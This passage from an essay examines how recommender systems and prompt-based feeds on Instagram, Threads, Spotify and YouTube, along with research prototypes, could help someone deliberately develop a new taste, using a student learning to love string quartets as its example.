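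People rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than chronological order did, so for political tweets at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

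Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets she had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Nobody used it as a feed, and its tweets were ones people had already said they wanted, so it couldn't show whether they would have liked such a feed better.

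The loss of tweets from the other side may point to a problem for aspirants, because people who approve items one at a time tend to approve what already suits them. Jane might well answer "indifferent" to a post about a Bartók quartet on the same day she asked for more chamber music.

### Feeds that take instructions

Four large services now accept requests in words. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained why in a passage quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. People used to shape what they saw by choosing whom to follow, he wrote, but once recommendations took over the main feed, their conversation with the system became "one-sided".

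Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a feed that takes instructions from users, first for Reels, the app's short videos, and by June 2026 for the rest of the app. Meta, which also owns Threads, announced a public version for that network in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) and a private one in *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). *You're in Control* (2025), by Spotify's co-president Gustav Söderström, introduced playlists that follow a written prompt. YouTube's custom feeds reached users in the United States on 27 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*.

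| Feature | What a user can enter | What the service does with it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of, added to a list the software has inferred | Changes recommendations across the app and labels posts with the topic behind them | The announcement gives no limit |
| Threads, Dear Algo | A public post asking for more or less of something | Changes the feed, and lets other people copy the request by reposting it | Three days |
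| Threads, Your Algo | The same kind of request, made privately | Changes the feed | One, three or seven days |
| Spotify, Prompted Playlist | A description in the user's own words, with rules | Builds a playlist from the prompt, the user's listening history and information about music, with notes on the songs | Refreshes daily or weekly, with no stated end |
| YouTube, custom feed | A description in the user's own words | Builds a separate feed beside the ordinary one | Until 30 days pass without use |

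Instagram and Threads let users name a topic and ask for more or less of it. Jane could enter "string quartets", but someone who already loves them could make the same request. Spotify and YouTube accept whole sentences, so she could type "I want to learn to like string quartets". The companies' own examples mostly concern an activity, a mood or a taste the user already has, such as songs for a five-kilometre run or guided meditations after work. One of YouTube's examples is "give me something different beyond my usual feed", which doesn't specify what kind of thing to show instead. The example closest to Jane's wish is in a news article, Android Central's *Spotify’s ‘Prompted Playlists’ lets you take more control of its algorithm*, which suggests that someone "looking to get into metalcore" could tell the playlist to start there and then offer songs she has never heard.

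Spotify also lets people edit its summary of their tastes (The Next Web, 2026). They can say that the profile is wrong, ask for more or less of a certain vibe, or add facts about their lives. In Spotify's example, a listener training for a marathon wants upbeat songs for her morning workouts. Like the man at the gym, she knows what the songs are for. Jane could add that she is taking a music class, which would at least explain to the software her sudden interest in Haydn.

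None of the announcements explains whether the software would treat "learn to like" differently from "like". If it doesn't, Jane will get a playlist suited to someone who already loves quartets. Even if it does, her stated goal won't determine which quartet she should hear first.

### The weight of the past and the length of a request

A prompted playlist draws on everything the listener has ever played on Spotify. Söderström presents this as an advantage because the result reflects "the full arc of your taste", but Jane has mostly played pop. Liang and Willemsen's listeners had a slider to set the balance between their own taste and the new genre, whereas Spotify doesn't publish the balance it uses. Jane could write "ignore what I usually play" in her prompt, but she would have trouble telling whether the instruction had worked.

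Instructing the software is easier for someone who knows the music she wants. In *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify*, a Platformer writer describes telling the software not to repeat albums or merely rank songs by play count. The result was a playlist that the writer recognised as right on hearing it, and that could run every day without further thought.

YouTube builds a custom feed only for users who have their watch and search histories turned on. But one early user, quoted by PPC Land, complained that the suggestions were irrelevant and ignored her history. Jane might prefer a feed that relied less on her history, as long as it recommended quartets.

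Time limits could cause Jane more trouble. Meta designed Dear Algo for temporary wishes, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding talk of a television series one hasn't caught up with. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the three-day limit might change. He added that if people engage with many of the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. That works for the basketball fan, but if Jane asks for a week of posts about quartets and scrolls past most of them, her request will expire and the main algorithm will have little reason to show her more. She would have to ask again every week until she started to enjoy them.

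A request with a time limit avoids preserving wishes the user has given up, as a watchlist can, but it may expire while she still holds the wish. YouTube's rule is a compromise because each visit restarts the 30 days, though Jane could still lose her feed in a busy month. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of a user's instructions, which she could revise whenever she changed her mind, with controls to strengthen or weaken each one. The proposal is partly for people who keep engaging with low-quality, addictive posts, but it would also suit Jane, who could reread in March what she had asked for in September and reword it.

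According to YouTube's help page, videos Jane watches in her custom feed join her history and may influence her main recommendations. The page doesn't explain how the software counts a video she abandons after four minutes, so asking for quartets and giving up on them might leave her with fewer quartets on the home page than before.

### Borrowed requests

Two of the services let people copy each other's instructions. On Threads, a user can repost someone else's Dear Algo request and apply it to her own feed. On Spotify, a Premium subscriber can share a prompt with another, who can use it to generate her own playlist, according to the help page *Prompted Playlists*. Jane could borrow a prompt from a viola player she admires. A prompt meant for beginners would probably suit her better, and a teacher could write one for the whole class and let Spotify adapt it to each student. The teacher would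 then choose the direction and some of the steps, and the software would fill in the rest.

Not every feature lets other people help, however. Instagram's personalization tool doesn't let users ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). If Jane follows a quartet, she can ask for more about quartets but not for more from that one. Users can't ask for fewer advertisements either, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

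### Whether people use these controls

The announcements leave out how much weight an instruction carries against predicted engagement and how many people give one. Social Media Today says, without giving figures, that people won't use Instagram's version. It also reports that YouTube now allows up to eight custom feeds at once and is replacing the topic buttons in its mobile app with them, which suggests that YouTube sees demand. YouTube says it is monitoring the feature's effect on views, watch time and revenue. A feed that got Jane through a few difficult quartets a month might look like a failure by those measures.

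Independent evidence about how people use these four services' controls is hard to find. The closest is an experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose users can choose among feeds that other people have built. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, note that people who describe a feed in their own words often fail to foresee gaps and awkward cases. They developed an interview that guides users through these, and in an online study participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to those made from their own unaided descriptions.

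This should help Jane somewhat. An interviewer could ask whether she wanted arrangements of pop songs, whole quartets or single movements, and she would probably find she had views on some of these. Callard's teacher drew more out of her in a similar way by saying "Another sentence." But the interview can draw out only wishes that Jane can recognise as her own. The experiment also measured which feed people preferred, not whether they came to care about anything new.

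### What a record of use leaves out

Records of use are best at showing whether people keep coming back. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers attracted sustained use from ordinary users. For someone trying to enter a field of scholarship, returning month after month is a good sign, and a short experiment would miss it. But a reader may return because the subject fascinates her or because she is afraid of missing a rival's paper.

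Records can also show that people have changed. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) tracks how the language of Bluesky users who engaged with particular feeds shifts over time, compared with that of similar users who did not. The paper argues that feeds draw people towards a common way of writing by repeatedly showing them the same topics and styles. The study is observational, so some users may already have been moving towards a feed's style before they took it up. Jane might begin to write about "the development section" after a few months of music posts, but so might Brad if he had an essay due, and Wolfson's social climber would pick up the language of wine in the same way.

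Prompts may be more informative than clicks. If Jane's first prompt was "something gentle to get me into string quartets" and a year later she was asking for late Beethoven, with two recordings of each piece so that she could compare them, she would seem to have learned to make distinctions she couldn't make before. But a user could also copy a prompt like the second one from a syllabus without having learned to make those distinctions. The services keep the current wording of prompts, so they could in principle keep earlier versions too.

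Abandonment is harder to interpret. Jane may delete the playlist because she has given up or because she now chooses her own quartets. Her later plays would usually show which, since if she were choosing her own, she would keep searching for quartets by name. They wouldn't show whether she had come to value quartets, so someone would have to ask her.

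## Prototypes and proposals for supporting an aspirant

Instagram, Threads, Spotify and YouTube added ways for users to write requests to recommenders that the companies had built for other purposes. A few researchers have instead designed recommenders whose main purpose is to help people develop.

In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed an early version of the idea, which they called eudaemonic systems after the Greek word for a flourishing life. People usually find the work, friends and books that suit them with the help of family and community, who know them well. Rodriguez and Watkins thought software could bring a good life to more people if it drew on linked public data about many parts of life. They pointed out that a service with data only on films can never recommend the perfect novel for the beach.

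Their most ambitious version would meet a person's needs before she felt them. She would trust the software to determine what was best for her, and "the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path". This fits awkwardly with their own view that people flourish by actively pursuing what they need. It would also not help Jane, because she has to work to feel a need for music at all, and the system could keep her contented without letting her start.

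### Lists beside the best list

In 2016, Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson proposed a more modest design, the recommender system for self-actualisation. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, quote its aim to "support users in developing, exploring, and understanding their own unique tastes and preferences". The psychologist Abraham Maslow, who made the term self-actualisation famous, used it to mean roughly becoming everything one already has the potential to be. That describes the banker who went to clown school better than it describes Jane, though "developing" tastes could cover her too.

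Most recommenders show a top-N list, the N items with the highest predicted scores. *Interactive Visualizations of Transparent User Models for Self-Actualization* (2022) describes a system by Wilkinson that keeps this list and adds others, and *Beyond the top-N* (2018) discusses algorithms for four new lists. The added lists cover what a list of the best predictions hides.

| Added list | What the top-N list hides |
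|---|---|
| Items the software expects her to dislike | Wrong predictions, which nobody will discover if she never sees the item |
| Items whose appeal to her it can't predict | Tastes she has had no occasion to show |
| New items | Work that too few people have tried for a reliable prediction |
| Controversial items | Work that people love or hate, so that its average score is middling |

Suppose ten listeners whose histories resemble Jane's have rated two quartets on a scale of 1 to 5. All ten gave the Haydn a 3. Five gave the late Beethoven a 5 and the other five gave it a 1, so it also averages 3. Neither piece would reach the top-N list, but the Beethoven would qualify as controversial, and Jane's reaction to it would be informative whether she liked it or not.

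The first list doesn't suit Jane well. It is meant to catch mistakes about what she already likes, but the software correctly predicts that, for now, she will dislike quartets. They would appear on the list with all the other music she dislikes. The four lists could still introduce an unfamiliar piece to someone who didn't know to ask for it, which is how Wolfson thinks many interests begin. They would give Jane more chances of being struck by something, but wouldn't guide her toward quartets in particular.

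### How users responded

Jaron Harambam and his co-authors asked people to think aloud while using a prototype news recommender. According to *Interactive Visualizations*, participants valued being able to see and correct their profiles and influence the algorithm, especially when these controls served personal goals.

Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Reading News with a Purpose*, tested whether a stated goal changes what people choose to read. They worked with a Dutch financial newspaper and recruited 58 Americans online. Each participant looked at four real readers' profiles, picked the one closest to her own interests, and saw a diagram of the topics that reader had and hadn't explored. She then chose three topics to read about under each of two goals. "Broaden your horizons" was meant to encourage small steps away from familiar subjects, and "discover the unexplored"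 larger ones.

People chose less familiar topics when the goal was to discover the unexplored. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with average familiarity scores of 1.00 against 1.01. The goal did not reliably affect how similar the chosen topics were to the reader's usual ones. Because the profile belonged to somebody else and nobody read any articles, the study supports only the claim that naming a goal can affect what people say they will read.

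Guesmi, Siepmann and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the EDUSS Framework for Self-Actualization Based on Transparent User Models*, interviewed ten researchers, mostly engineers and computer scientists, about a recommender of scientific papers. The software infers a researcher's interests from her publications and displays them for her to edit. One page suggests new interests close to her own by finding the three topics that the Wikipedia article on each interest links to most often. Another suggests more distant ones by picking three random pages from each Wikipedia category the article belongs to.

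Nine of the ten thought they could correct the software's wrong assumptions about them. Six agreed that it helped them expand their interests, and six that it helped them find surprising ones. The others had reservations, often about the quality of the suggestions. The interviewers also asked what makes a good researcher, and whether the system would help the participants become better ones. Eight did not fully agree that it would. Four doubted that any application could do this, and six mentioned qualities, such as honesty, that it could not help them develop.

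Those two questions are close to what one should ask an aspirant, because she describes the person she hopes to become before she judges the tool. But the sessions lasted less than two hours, so the answers were predictions. The weak suggestions may also reflect this version more than the idea, since it drew on random encyclopedia pages, and a good supervisor would not choose a student's next subject that way.

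A study of LuckyFind, a system that recommends surprising health articles, found that surprise reduced users' satisfaction only slightly and that over half of them changed their preferences. The changes included finding new areas, dropping old ones and becoming more attached to existing interests, so the figure doesn't show how many people came to care about something new.

*Testing a recommender system for self-actualization* (2018) describes a plan for testing a system that supports users' aspirations, but it reports no results. Jannach and colleagues complain more generally that researchers evaluate most new recommenders on stored film or shopping data, without any users, and they call for studies that follow people over time.

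### Talking about a future self

*You Today, Better Tomorrow* (2024) proposes that recommenders should help people explore and meet the needs of their "future potential selves". It argues that conversation suits this purpose because a person can explain what she wants on several levels, and the software can bring up her aspirations without waiting for a request. The paper presents itself as a provocation, not an experiment, and it acknowledges that such a system might threaten people's agency.

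It also describes these future selves as detached from a person's past and present identities. Jane's teacher would not want to go that far, because she starts from what Jane can already hear. Serving a potential self is also not enough, because Jane has many, including the one who loves the game, and she has to say which one she is trying to become.

*User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports on people who made their own music recommenders by talking with a large language model. The paper concludes that this helped them reflect on, organise and better understand their musical tastes, a process it calls self-discovery. This resembles what Brown hopes for from recommenders that users can talk to. Jane might learn from such a conversation why she likes the pop songs she does. She would then know her present taste better, and perhaps have a clearer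 idea of where to start.

### A direction Jane can revise

The parts of a recommender for aspirants are spread across these proposals, the experiments and the commercial feeds. Suppose a designer combined them for Jane.

Jane would begin by declaring a goal, perhaps writing in September, "I want to learn to love string quartets. I don't enjoy them yet. Offer me one two evenings a week until Christmas, even if I give up on some." The service would store this apart from her listening history, so skipping six quartets could not cancel it, and she could reword it at any time. The studies by Sullivan, Guesmi and their colleagues suggest that people can correct a profile and that a stated goal has some effect on what they choose. The Bluesky experiment suggests that an interview would help Jane write a better request. None of this research shows that declaring a goal helps anyone acquire a value,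 so that part remains a proposal.

*Interactive Visualizations* describes tutoring software that goes further than a settings page, in which the student and the software work out an assessment of her abilities together. Jane and the service could work out her direction in the same way. If she kept replaying the slow movements and abandoning the rest, the service could suggest changing her direction from "string quartets" to "slow movements" for a month, and she could refuse.

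A critic may object that a service designed to change Jane's tastes is manipulating her. We could test this by asking whether she agreed to the change, knows how the service is bringing it about, can easily leave, and is later glad of the change. Below, we compare three versions of the service on these questions.

| | Quartets, offered openly | Quartets, with the comedies quietly hidden | The game, which she never asked for |
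|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | To the goal but not the method | No |
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Easy exit | Yes | No, because she doesn't know what to undo | Yes, though she will want to leave less each week |
| Later endorsement | If it works | Probably | Yes |

The last row shows the flaw in using later endorsement as a test. A person whose tastes have changed judges the change by her new tastes, so a thorough enough change will win her approval, as it did with Carroll's conspiracy theorist. Endorsement is most doubtful for the open version, although that version seems the most respectful. Her regret would therefore count more strongly against the service than her approval would count for it.

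Disclosure isn't enough by itself either. Ashton and Franklin side with those who think a person can be manipulated even when she knows it is happening and understands how it works, rather than with the philosophers who think manipulation has to be hidden. People who have read about slot machines still play them. Consent best distinguishes the first column from the third, although Jane can only consent roughly, as she did when she enrolled in the class. The service could partly make up for this by asking again as she learns more, and by keeping a record of what it showed her and why, so that she can judge the method as well as the outcome. A patient manipulator could still pass all four tests by first changing what she was willing to agree to. A teacher or friend who knew her before she started would have a better chance of noticing.

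### Which quartet comes next

The service then has to choose the pieces. It could order them by difficulty, which is not the same as distance from Jane's present taste. A dense film score may be close to what she already plays but harder to follow than a Haydn minuet with one clear, recurring tune. Teachers could grade the pieces for difficulty, or the software could estimate it from how often beginners at each stage reach the end.

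The evidence for this step is indirect. In a small experiment by Nonnemaker and colleagues, people who moved toward a genre in gradual steps liked it more than those who started in the middle of it, but the steps were ordered by similarity, not difficulty. Jannach and colleagues report that some recommenders of health advice consider what a patient can do. They also warn that educational software that suggests only courses where it predicts a good grade may suggest only easy ones, when harder courses might help the student more. The same mistake in music would be to give Jane only minuets because she finishes them. Nobody has established how hard the next piece should be, so ordering quartets in this way is a proposal.

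The service could also learn from people who have made the same change. Lyngs and Morewedge, with their colleagues, have suggested versions of this. It's easy to get wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| First piece | Began | Still listening after three months | Came to love quartets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Beethoven | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| Haydn | 500 | 300 | 150 |

If the software studies only those who kept listening, Beethoven looks better, since 80 per cent of his listeners came to love quartets, compared with 50 per cent of Haydn's. Among everyone who began, the figures are 30 per cent for Haydn and 8 per cent for Beethoven. Even the full count could mislead if those who chose Beethoven had mostly played the violin as children, because their results would be a poor guide to Jane's. A further proposal could deal with this by having the service pick the first piece at random,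 from several that a teacher thinks suitable, for listeners who agree to it.

Another objection is that the service now does much of the choosing. If becoming a music lover is supposed to be Jane's own work, software that picks every piece may take away the work that would make the value hers. Rodriguez and Watkins's computed path is the extreme case. Knijnenburg and his co-authors had a similar worry and wanted recommenders to help people make decisions instead of deciding for them.

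The objection applies only to some choices. Students don't usually write their own syllabus, and nobody thinks that makes their learning the teacher's. At first, the most important work is listening closely, comparing performances and trying to say what happened in the music. The experiments in which novices evaluated challenging portraits support this. But music lovers also choose what to listen to, so Jane will have to learn to choose at some point. The service could pick the pieces in the first month, then offer two at a time and ask her to choose and say why, and by spring leave the choice to her unless she asks for help. This gradual handover is a proposal based on Callard's idea that aspirants rely on their helpers less and less.

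### Explaining a piece and reading a skip

Many recommenders already display reasons for their choices, such as "because you listened to Haydn", but a teacher would tell Jane what to listen for. When Jane gave up on the quartet after four minutes, she had lost track of the opening tune. A teacher might have told her beforehand that the tune moves to the cello, or asked her afterwards where she thought it had gone. Asking would often be better because it gives Jane something to do.

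The experiments on introducing unfamiliar songs and on training people to reflect on paintings give this step some support, though they measured interest and liking, not understanding. *Interactive Visualizations* reports that explanations in tutoring software made students trust the hints more and want to use them again. That trust could be a problem if the explanation is wrong. A language model might describe a cello tune that isn't in the piece, and Jane would probably assume she had failed to hear it.

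However well the service explains, she will skip some pieces. A recommender would ordinarily take a skip as a sign of dislike. For someone who has declared a direction, the service could consider difficulty first, and a little probability shows how it could then tell the two apart. Suppose that, given Jane's request, the software puts the chance that she merely finds quartets difficult at 70 per cent, and the chance that she is never going to like them at 30 per cent. Suppose also that these are the chances of her skipping:

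| | Hard quartet | Easy quartet |
|---|---|---|
| If she merely finds quartets difficult | 80% | 30% |
| If she is never going to like them | 90% | 90% |

After one skipped hard quartet, the chance that difficulty explains the skip is (0.7 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 67 per cent. After six, it is still 54 per cent, if we treat the skips as independent. A service that keeps sending her hard quartets therefore learns little about why she skips them. If it sends her an easy one instead and she finishes it, the chance that difficulty is the explanation rises from 70 to 94 per cent. If she skips the easy one, it falls to 44 per cent. The sensible response to a skip is therefore to try something easier before giving up on the whole genre, as a teacher would.

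The service could also ask her why she skipped something, with buttons for "too hard", "not tonight" and "not for me". *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites earlier research by Liang on the importance of people's own reports for tracking changes in their preferences and goals. In the black hole experiment, interest fell after a difficult article, which shows that difficulty can look like dislike. This way of treating skips is a proposal, since none of these studies tested it in a recommender. The probabilities above would have to come from real beginners.

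### Progress without a score

Showing Jane her progress, perhaps with a bar that puts her 40 per cent of the way to loving chamber music, risks what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets the simplified version take over. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about steps, even on days when her knees need a rest.

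Jane is more exposed to this than the walker. Before she bought the counter, the walker knew what it was like to feel well, and she can notice that her knees hurt. Jane has only a partial idea of what loving music is, so she has less to check the number against. If the bar rises whenever she finishes a quartet, she could fill it by putting quartets on while she cooks, and come to believe that this is what music lovers do.

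Jane already relies on simplified rewards, the grade and the chocolate, as stand-ins, and Callard thinks they are a legitimate part of aspiring. But Jane treats them as temporary, and chocolate is not easily mistaken for the love of music, whereas a progress bar labelled "appreciation" is presented as a measure of what she is after. The research on rewards is a further reason to be wary of badges.

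Hiding all the software's estimates from her would also have a drawback. *Interactive Visualizations* reports that showing students the software's picture of what they know can help them reflect and plan, and lets them correct mistakes. One study it cites found that adding such a display to an educational recommender increased students' engagement, though it could make the system harder to navigate.

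The service might use its numbers only to choose pieces, and give Jane remarks about particular ones. It could tell her that in September she stopped this movement at the point where the tune disappears and that last night she played that passage twice, then ask what she heard. She could disagree, for example by saying that she had been distracted. Such a remark is harder to turn into a goal than a score is, though a determined person could probably do it. The proposal to use remarks rather than scores is based on Nguyen's argument and the experiments with rewards, not on a direct comparison of the two.

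### Whether to go on

The service should ask Jane at intervals whether she wants to continue, but not right after a dull quartet, when her motivation would be lowest, or every week, which would encourage her to check her progress too often. She could set the date herself in September, say for the last week of term. On that date, the service could show her the request she wrote, play her a piece she had abandoned in the first month, and then ask whether she wanted to go on, change direction or stop. Commercial feeds that expire after a few days or a month of disuse prompt this decision only by accident. Asking on a date she chose is a proposal, which draws on evidence that many people will set limits on their phone use in advance and keep to them.

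If Jane asks the service to stop, it should stop without sending reminders. It's harder to know what to do when she hasn't asked to stop but is making no progress. On Callard's account, only someone who knows both the music and the aspirant may tell her to give up. A record of every piece Jane has played might not show whether she was bored, tired or about to hear something in the music. The software could tell her that she has finished two quartets since October and suggest that she talk to her teacher. It should be cautious about telling her that listeners like her rarely succeed, since the remark might cause her to fail. No experiment has shown when such advice helps, so it's safer to leave that judgment to a person.

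The service should also stop if it succeeds. Once Jane is choosing her own quartets, she no longer needs the lessons. She may still want a recommender, but an ordinary one would serve her well enough because her listening now reflects what she wants.

### Who would build it

A company that depends on engagement has little reason to build any of this. Jannach and colleagues describe how companies usually pursue engagement to keep users and so raise advertising revenue. In her first months, Jane would abandon some pieces partway through, listen for less time on some evenings and not listen at all on others. A short trial would count against her quartets, as it did in the thirteen-week example, and the company already has an incentive to steer her towards whatever she will play most. It would also be paying for a feature that she should need less over time if it works.

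Platforms also have some incentive to support aspirants. *Interactive Content Diversity* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which software that explored, instead of always making safe recommendations, improved users' long-term experience. Jannach and colleagues argue that a social purpose can help a platform stand out, much as it does for independent newspapers. In the experiment with news articles, people said they would pay slightly more for recommendations based on their ideal preferences, though they had read only one article.

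Other organisations might find such a service easier to justify financially. A music school could run one for its students, and a public library could offer one to anybody. A concert hall would gain directly from Jane's success, because a listener who can choose her own quartets also buys tickets. It would have good reason to help her through the dull months and let her leave the service once she could manage by herself, but little reason to tell her that quartets might not be for her.
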